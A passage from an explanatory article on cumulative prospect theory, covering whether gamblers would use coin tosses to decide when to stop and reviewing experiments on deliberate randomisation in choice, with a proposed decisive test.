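| −$3.79 | 76.5% |

It is worth $3.67 to the gambler. For a given average loss, he minimises the weighted loss by choosing the probability of losing, p, at which w⁻(p)/p is lowest. That probability is 76.5%, where the ratio is about 0.80.

In a fair game, each percentage point added to the chance of winning $100 must come with an extra $1 of average losses. After weighting and loss aversion, that $1 lowers the value of the gamble to him by 2.25 × 0.80, or $1.80. He therefore raises his chance of winning until one more percentage point would add only $1.80 of value, which happens at 2.9%. The chances of winning and losing then add up to 79.4%, and he stays at $0 the rest of the time. If his loss aversion were below about 1.2, he would never stay at $0. Tse also finds a best lottery of the same form for an agent with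 logarithmic utility for gains and a different weighting function.

Even here, the lottery alone doesn't determine what a naive agent does, because several plans can produce it:

| Plan that produces the lottery | What a naive agent using it does at $0 |
|---|---|
| Wait until he is up $79.40 or down $3.01, then stop on reaching $100, $0 or −$3.79 | Never stops |
| Leave at once with probability 20.6%, otherwise stop at $100 or −$3.79 | Stops almost immediately |
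| Leave at a constant rate while at $0, and otherwise stop at $100 or −$3.79 | May stop on any visit |

The first plan uses no coin. A naive agent who follows it starts again when he returns to $0, instead of stopping there. With the second plan, he tosses the coin again each time he returns to $0. A continuously moving balance that starts at $0 returns there infinitely often in any interval, however short, so he soon gets a toss that means he should leave.

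Tse considers the third plan the most reasonable for a naive agent, since it depends only on his current winnings and so is the same at every visit to $0. Under that assumption he may stop, and Ebert and Strack's conclusion no longer holds. But this result depends heavily on the assumption, since the same preferences are also consistent with never stopping and with stopping at once.

### Losses still keep the naive agent playing

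The coin helps an agent less when he is losing. Tse also studies a share whose price moves by percentages with no upward or downward trend. The investor has utility exponents of 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses, loss aversion of 1.25, and a weighting exponent of 0.7. If the reference point is £100, a naive investor may sell at any price above £101.50 but never below it. If the price never gets that high, he holds the share while it falls towards zero.

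Hu and colleagues find the same pattern in a casino with a $1 minimum bet. The minimum rules out very small bets, so neither Ebert and Strack's proof nor Tse's continuous model applies. Suppose a naive gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters has one round left. If he is down $1, he plays, because playing is worth −1.88 and leaving is worth −2.25. If he is up $1, he leaves, because leaving is worth 1 and playing is worth 0.77.

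The gambler therefore plays when he is behind and leaves when he is ahead. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds in the last round for gains and losses of any size, under mild conditions on the weighting functions. Letting him decide by coin toss doesn't change this, because when he is losing, playing with certainty is his best choice. If he is losing earlier in the game, he can plan to play just one more round, which is better than leaving, so he never stops at a loss before the deadline.

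Either part of CPT alone would make the gambler who is down $1 keep playing. Playing would be worth −2.07 with only the S-shaped utility function and −2.04 with only probability weighting, compared with −2.25 for leaving. Ebert and Strack's result, by contrast, depends on probability weighting to make the agent continue when he is ahead.

These findings are compatible with the reply to Ebert and Strack, since the naive agents in Tse's examples stop only at or above the reference point. Tse and colleagues also found that, for most realistic parameters, a naive gambler without a deadline almost never stops at a loss. In these models, randomising can therefore explain why a naive agent sometimes takes a profit, but not why he would accept a loss.

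Making the agent's preferences closer to expected utility doesn't necessarily help either. In *Never stop or never start?*, He and Hu (2024) find that a naive agent whose preferences are a mixture of expected utility and CPT still never stops for a wide range of CPT parameters.

### Sophisticated agents who never start

A sophisticated agent who knows he will not keep to a good plan may refuse to start it. *Never, Ever Getting Started* finds that under realistic versions of prospect theory, a sophisticated agent who can't commit to a plan never gambles or invests in shares, however high the expected gains.

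The plan to stop at a loss of $1 or a gain of $19 suggests why. Suppose the gambler is up $18.90. If he continues, he has a 99.5% chance of reaching $19 and a 0.5% chance of ending $1 down. He greatly overweights the small chance of the loss, so continuing is worth only 18.06 to him and he prefers to take the $18.90. A sophisticated gambler foresees this and lowers his upper limit, but the same problem appears just below the new limit.

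He and Hu prove a general version of this result. They look for an intra-personal equilibrium, a strategy the agent never wants to depart from, given that he will follow it later. If the agent overweights unlikely worst outcomes strongly enough, no strategy with one upper and one lower limit is an equilibrium.

The prediction that a sophisticated agent never gambles depends partly on how the model defines consistent behaviour. *Never, Ever Getting Started* uses one definition of equilibrium, while He and Hu use another and work out exactly when stopping everywhere satisfies it. For some common weighting functions it doesn't, so the agent may start gambling.

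Whether the agent keeps to the plan also depends on the gamble. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) considers cases that don't meet the assumptions behind the two extreme results. In these cases, both naive and sophisticated agents may start the gamble and stop when the price reaches a single threshold, depending on how the price moves and what the agent receives on stopping.

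### From naive to sophisticated

The same paper treats strategic reasoning as a repeated calculation that turns one strategy into another. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) applies this idea to the casino with coin tosses. A naive gambler sees what he actually does at every point in the game, assumes that he will do the same next time, and chooses his best action at each point again. He repeats this until his strategy stops changing.

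In the two-round example with a utility exponent of 0.95, one repetition is enough for the gambler to see that he leaves after a win and plays again after a loss. He realises that entering is worth −0.40 without a coin and that no coin toss at the door can make it worthwhile, so he stays out.

Hu and Zhou prove that a game of T rounds needs at most T − 1 repetitions. Naive and sophisticated gamblers already make the same choice before the last bet, since neither has later choices to predict. The first repetition corrects the second-to-last choice, and each further repetition corrects at least one more.

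One test of this uses a five-round game with a utility exponent of 0.9, loss aversion of 1.5 and a weighting exponent of 0.5. At first, the naive gambler enters, mostly leaves when ahead and keeps playing when behind. If he is back at zero after two bets, he randomises, leaving with probability 23%. After one repetition he stays out, and after two his whole strategy matches the sophisticated gambler's. Two repetitions are also enough if he starts by tossing a fair coin at every point.

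In a second example, the utility exponent is 0.5 and the weighting exponent is 0.9, and one repetition is enough. Hu and Zhou conclude that stronger probability weighting makes a gambler more inconsistent and requires more repetitions. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the utility exponent also differs between the two examples.

Oddly, the naive gambler in the second example stays out at first but enters with a small probability after one repetition. If staying out was the best of all possible plans, learning that some of those plans are unrealistic can't make entering strictly better. Either the two choices tie, or the numerical search missed the best plan in one of the calculations.

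A real gambler would also find it harder to learn this way, because the procedure assumes he sees what he would do at every point in the game, including points he rarely or never reaches. For example, someone who always leaves after his first win never finds out what he would do if he were $3 ahead.

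## Test whether people randomise for this reason

People often give different answers when an experimenter repeats the same choice, and some pay to settle the choice by a coin flip. CPT is only one possible explanation. To tell the explanations apart, we need choices for which they predict different behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

In 1985, Machina suggested that people may vary their answers on purpose. Someone who prefers a mixture to either of its components, but isn't offered the mixture, can create it by choosing each component some of the time. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a general model. The agent considers every lottery she could get by randomising over the available options, then randomises with the probabilities that produce the best one. She values randomising only for the final lottery it produces.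 One of the paper's examples is an agent with an inverse-S weighting function.

Suppose a CPT agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters can choose among three options:

- a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise $2, worth $5.19 to her
- a 5% chance of $30 and otherwise $2, worth $5.14
- $5.50 for certain

If she had to pick one option, she would take the $5.50. But choosing the first lottery with 60% probability and the second with 40% is worth $5.85 to her. Without the second lottery, she would take the $5.50, and her chance of choosing the first lottery would fall from 60% to zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that when people randomise deliberately, removing one option must sometimes make another less likely to be chosen.

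Random utility models rule the pattern out. In these models a person's tastes vary from moment to moment, and each choice is the best for the tastes of that moment. Removing an option can then never make another option less likely to be chosen. In other models, tastes are stable but people make errors, more often when two options are almost equally good. People may also not know which option they prefer, or may enjoy randomising for its own sake.

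| Explanation | Would the person pay for a coin? | Would they ever choose a plainly worse option? | What if they can choose between their own mixture and one of its components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT | Sometimes | No | They keep the mixture |
| Changing tastes | No | No | It depends on their tastes at that moment |
| Errors | Only by mistake | Sometimes | They lean towards whichever component they favoured before |
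| Uncertain preferences | Possibly | No | They are still unsure |
| Enjoyment of randomising | Yes | Possibly | They may randomise again |

A CPT agent never chooses a plainly worse option, because CPT respects stochastic dominance.

### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries whose payoffs depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, each of ten pairs came up three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round, so a student who picked one lottery twice and the other once in effect mixed them two to one.

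When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did when the repetitions were in a row. Tastes are unlikely to change within a few seconds. The students didn't seem to be reconsidering either, since the median response to the four pairs classed as hard, where neither lottery was clearly better, took 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds after that. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who had switched on consecutive questions gave answers that coders classed as deliberate. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

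The students could also pay 5 cents to let a simulated coin flip choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Changing tastes alone do not easily explain this, because a person who maximises expected utility at each moment would never pay for a coin flip.

Raising the stakes made little difference. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 other students one of the hard questions with payoffs ten times as large, half of them switched. Students also switched when choosing between payments at different dates (34%) and between ways of dividing money among three people (42%).

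These results are good evidence that some people randomise on purpose, but not that CPT explains why. In one hard pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. A CPT agent with the median parameters values the first lottery at 49 tokens, and choosing the second one time in three would lower this to 46. Yet 48% of students switched between the two when the pair came up three times in a row.

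The same calculation predicts no mixing in any of the four hard pairs. In each pair, one lottery guarantees a larger minimum payment, and mixing makes that payment uncertain. An inverse-S weighting function heavily penalises the loss of that guarantee. The typical weighting function therefore would not explain why so many students switched, although individual students may have had quite different ones.

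Agranov and Ortoleva also gave the students versions of the Allais paradox. Those whose answers violated expected utility were somewhat more likely to switch answers when asked the same question several times in a row, with a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between violating expected utility and paying for the coin was 0.16, which was not statistically significant. An inverse-S weighting function can produce both the violations and the switching, but so can the model of an agent who has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the most pessimistic one.

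### Laboratory coin tosses and university applications

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker looked for deliberate randomising in the laboratory and in real decisions. Agranov and Ortoleva report that between 15% and 53% of the laboratory participants in that study chose a lottery between the available allocations instead of picking one. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker suggest that people may randomise to avoid responsibility for the decision.

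Their field data come from the German clearinghouse for university admissions. Applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one counts. Many applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even when they had no strategic reason to. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add that a survey of applicants suggests they did this intentionally.

This is evidence of randomising in an important decision, but CPT is a poor explanation for it. If honest ranking is the best strategy, then for any given university, it gives an applicant at least as good a chance as any other ranking of getting into that university or one they prefer. Sometimes submitting a different ranking would therefore mean sometimes choosing a dominated option. An applicant who wants to avoid responsibility, or who can't decide between two universities, would have a reason to submit conflicting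 rankings.

### Choosing the mixture directly

Repeated choices reveal a preferred mixture only indirectly. In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let 144 students choose a mixture directly with a slider. Each of 79 tasks offered two lotteries over prizes of $2, $10 and $30. As a student moved the slider, a pie chart showed the final chances of each prize, so students didn't have to work out the probabilities of a two-stage lottery. None of the available mixtures dominated another.

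Mixtures made up 44.6% of all choices, and 136 of the 144 students chose at least one. Expected utility could describe only one student's choices. Random slider movements would not explain the results, since 98% of students were more consistent than 95% of simulated people who chose at random.

Students also faced two of the pairs later as ordinary choices, three times in a row. The proportions they chose on the slider correlated with how often they picked each lottery, at 0.42 for one pair and 0.33 for the other, so the two behaviours are only moderately related.

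These two pairs also allow a rough test of CPT, because with the median parameters it predicts opposite behaviour for them. The bottom row of the table contains the two lotteries from the three-option example.

| Pair | Average payoffs | CPT prediction | Students who always took the first lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 with a 10% chance of $30 instead, or $2 with a 35% chance of $30 instead | $12.00 and $11.80 | Always take the first | 58 of 144 |
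| $2 with a 50% chance of $10 instead, or $2 with a 5% chance of $30 instead | $6.00 and $3.40 | Take the second about 40% of the time | 112 of 144 |

The last column counts students who put the slider fully on the first lottery and also chose it all three times. Most students didn't mix in the pair where CPT predicts a large benefit from mixing, and most departed from the first lottery in the pair where CPT predicts they would stick to it. Their choices seemed to depend more on how close the average payoffs were than on the curvature of a weighting function.

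This is a serious problem for CPT with typical parameters, though two pairs aren't conclusive. The predicted mixture of the $2-or-$10 and $2-or-$30 lotteries gives only a 2% chance of $30. Tversky and Kahneman's formula is unreliable for chances that small, and someone who ignores a 2% chance has no reason to mix.

### Mixing in a worse bet

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, tested whether people mix even when one option dominates. They told 84 students that a ball would be drawn from a cage containing balls numbered 1 to 20. In one question, the first bet paid $25 for balls 1 to 15 (a 75% chance), and the second paid $25 for balls 16 to 20 (a 25% chance). Both paid $5 otherwise. Each student made this choice twenty times on one screen, and the experimenters paid for one of the twenty choices, picked at random.

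The best answer is to pick the first bet twenty times. Across six such questions, in which the better bet had between a 55% and 80% chance of winning, 64% of students mixed in at least one, where mixing means choosing the same bet fewer than 18 times out of 20. Students who mixed had an expected payment of $17.14, compared with $18.35 for those who didn't.

CPT cannot explain this. Agranov and colleagues also rule out the other main theories that respect stochastic dominance, including the model with several utility functions. They found that 52% of students mixed in every setting, which included these questions, choices between a risky bet and a sure $15, and two kinds of game, while 17% never mixed.

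Agranov and Ortoleva found almost no mixing when one lottery was better, but in their dominated pairs the better lottery paid at least as much on every face of the die. Here the worse bet wins whenever the better one loses, so a student may mistakenly feel that choosing both covers more of the balls, even though only one of the twenty choices counts.

Agranov and colleagues tried several ways of changing this behaviour:

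- When a single draw determined the result of all twenty choices, students mixed just as much. They were therefore not simply expecting a different number to be due after a run of similar ones.
- When online participants read that they would be doing the researchers a favour by choosing the same bet every time, they also mixed just as much.
- When students made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed in a worse bet fell from 64% to 41%. Mixing between the risky bet and the sure $15 didn't fall significantly.
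- When students made each choice only once, more than 90% picked the better bet.

Some people probably mix in a worse bet because they misunderstand what twenty repetitions mean, and they stop once they can consider each choice separately. Mixing between a risky and a safe option is more stable, which suggests it reflects a real preference.

CPT could account for people who mix only when neither option dominates. They made up 7% of students in the original version and 23% in the one-at-a-time version. But with the median parameters, CPT predicts that even they would not mix between $15 and any of the six risky bets.

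Another result counts against any theory in which people care only about the final chances. If the better bet wins 80% of the time, a student can produce any overall chance of winning $25 from 20% to 80%. If it wins 75% of the time, the range is 25% to 75%. Under such a theory, a student who chooses 60% from the wider range should also choose it from the narrower one, since it is still available. Where Agranov and colleagues could make such a comparison, students violated this requirement 82% of the time.

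A model in which people enjoy the act of randomising fits better. It predicts that people pick the risky bet more often as its chance of winning rises. Students who mixed violated this prediction in fewer than three of their fifteen comparisons on average. But Agranov and colleagues admit that the model does little more than assume what it is meant to explain.

### Do people still want the mixture they made?

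Someone who creates a mixture because it is the best lottery available should choose it again. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested this with 900 online participants and excluded 224 of them from the analysis, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In the first part, participants mixed pairs of lotteries in whatever proportions they liked. In the second, they could mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Anyone who thought the mixture was best should put all the weight on it. This applies to a CPT agent too, because every lottery available in the second part was also available in the first.

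Adeney counted an answer as consistent with a preference for mixtures if the person put at least 90% of the weight on their own mixture. The figures cover only cases where the person had made a genuine mixture in the first part.

| Version | Consistent with a liking for mixtures | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 18.2% |
| Ten repeated choices | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Slider, with a notice that one lottery came from the first part | 23.7% | 18.2% |

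Without the notice, people kept their mixture less often than random answers would predict. The notice raised the rate above that level, so some people had probably failed to recognise the mixture they had made. But with the notice, more than three quarters of answers still didn't fit the theory.

The test is strict, because a person may lose very little by departing from their best mixture. Suppose the CPT agent from the three-option example has already formed the mixture worth $5.85. If she then puts a sixth of the weight on the $2-or-$10 lottery and the rest on her mixture, she loses less than 1 cent, but her answer counts as evidence against a liking for mixtures. Participants had little reason to be so exact, since only one in five received a bonus.

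Adeney concludes that noise is the main explanation because about 76% of slider answers are consistent with it. If noise is the explanation, a person who favours a lottery in the first part should also favour it over the mixture in the second. Random answers would fit this prediction 60% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. People who split the weight evenly in the first part count as consistent whatever they do next, and they gave about 40% of the supporting answers. Without them, about 65% of answers fit, compared with 55% by chance.

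The experiment gives little support to uncertain preferences as an explanation for randomising. Participants could skip a question and accept an undisclosed mixture, but they did so only 9% of the time in the slider version. Those who skipped a pair in the first part usually answered the related question in the second.

### How much of the switching is noise?

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that people can choose inconsistently without wanting to randomise. The closer two options are in value, the more often a noisy judgement will put the wrong one ahead. They accept that some people like to randomise when an experiment draws attention to the possibility, and they regard Agranov and Ortoleva's consecutive questions as convincing evidence of this. But they dispute that a wish to randomise explains ordinary inconsistency.

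They begin with Agranov and Ortoleva's finding that people switched on hard pairs and hardly ever on easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in expected utility could not explain this. But the average payoffs differ by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the labels largely separate pairs whose average payoffs are close from pairs whose average payoffs are far apart.

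In an experiment with 103 students, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate each student's utility function. Each student also chose between the lotteries in 37 other pairs, seeing each pair four times, with the repetitions spaced far apart. The estimated difference in expected utility between the two lotteries in a pair predicted how consistently students chose between them and how often they chose to randomise in a later task. In that task, students could pick an urn that gave them the first lottery with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the second lottery otherwise.

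Each urn matched a possible split of the four choices. If students chose inconsistently to create the mixture they wanted, someone who picked the 75% urn should have chosen the first lottery about three times out of four. But when students picked one of the three mixed urns, their earlier choices matched it only 15% of the time.

A student who mentally tossed a suitable coin each time would often miss an exact match by chance, but would still match about 40% of the time. The actual rate of 15% is much lower, which is strong evidence that most inconsistent choices did not come from a wish for a particular mixture.

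Two online experiments suggest that people seldom choose a coin when it is one of the listed options. In one, 225 participants could choose one of two lotteries or let a free coin toss decide. They took the coin 4.7% of the time, and 5.5% of the time when a "tax" halved every prize. With the usual power utility, halving the prizes multiplies every CPT value by the same number, so it wouldn't change a CPT agent's best coin. Halving does bring the options' values closer together, which would explain the increase, but the increase is tiny. In the other experiment, participants took a coin that cost money only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never took it.

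Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Beyond Noise*, a replication with 109 students and a new set of lotteries. In hard pairs, 38% of choices differed from the student's first answer when repetitions were far apart, and 27% did when they came in a row. They treat the difference as noise and much of the remaining 27% as deliberate. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that a person may judge the options afresh each time, even when a question is repeated immediately. If so, switching in consecutive repetitions could still be noise.

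Manghi and colleagues find that people switch most often between two lotteries when each has an advantage over the other, as when one has a better chance of the top prize but also a greater chance of paying nothing. They suggest that people occasionally try for the top prize. The switching pattern fits CPT loosely, since mixing can help a CPT agent only if each option has some advantage over the other. It also fits the idea that people switch because such options are hard to compare.

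The paper's claim that closeness in average payoff doesn't matter is less secure. One of its regressions shows no effect, but in two others, which take account of conflict, people switch significantly less when the averages are further apart. Its evidence against difficulty as a cause is also weak, because the "easy" and "hard" labels barely separate some pairs. In the pilot study, 71% of people chose the same lottery in one "easy" pair, and 68% did in one "hard" pair.

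### A decisive test of CPT

A test of CPT needs each person's weighting function. The experimenter could estimate it from simple choices in which nobody can randomise, then offer new pairs where that function predicts either a clear gain or a clear loss from mixing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' experiment with the urns already follows these two steps, but it estimates a utility function and assumes linear weighting.

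The two options should be equally close in value in each new pair, since otherwise noise and CPT may predict the same pattern. Two pairs from the earlier discussion of the curvature rule would suit someone with the median parameters. The first pair offers unlikely gains, with a choice between a 10% chance of $100 and a 3% chance of $200. The second offers likely gains, with a choice between a 60% chance of $200 (otherwise $100) and a 93% chance of $200 (otherwise nothing).

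Both pairs are close to a tie, so if choices are noisy, this person should switch often in both. CPT predicts that they will choose the toss for the unlikely gains and refuse it for the likely ones. For losses it predicts the reverse, which few other explanations would. People whose weighting functions are nearly linear should have little interest in the toss in any of these cases.

The experiment would also need a pair of options in which one dominates the other, to identify people who mix whatever the options are. Showing the mixture as a single lottery, as Feldman and Rehbeck did, would distinguish a liking for its final probabilities from a liking for coin flips. Adeney's test is too strict, so the experiment could instead offer people their chosen mixture again, with a noticeable cost for giving it up. The estimates would have to cover probabilities below 5%, where much of the predicted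 gain from mixing arises but Tversky and Kahneman's formula is least reliable.

### Testing stopping plans

These experiments all involve single choices, so they don't show whether gamblers would use a coin to decide when to stop. Testing this would require a game in which participants can choose, before the first bet, a probability of leaving at each point. Watching when they leave would not be enough, because different plans can produce the same final lottery.

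A two-round game would give the clearest results, since in longer games participants could use the order of their wins and losses in place of a coin. The experiment could hold one group to its plan and let another change its plan after each bet. If CPT is right, people with suitable weighting functions should sometimes toss a coin before the first bet, and those who can change their plans should often abandon them after a win. A longer game could test whether offering a coin makes people more willing to stop while they are ahead, as the reply to the never-stopping prediction suggests.

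The main obstacle is that the predicted gains are small. In the earlier two-round examples, the largest benefit from a coin was about $15 when each bet was $1,000, so with $10 bets it would be about 15 cents. Participants would lose almost nothing by ignoring the coin, so their ignoring it would be only weak evidence against CPT. The experimenter would have to choose stakes and odds for each participant that made the benefit noticeable.
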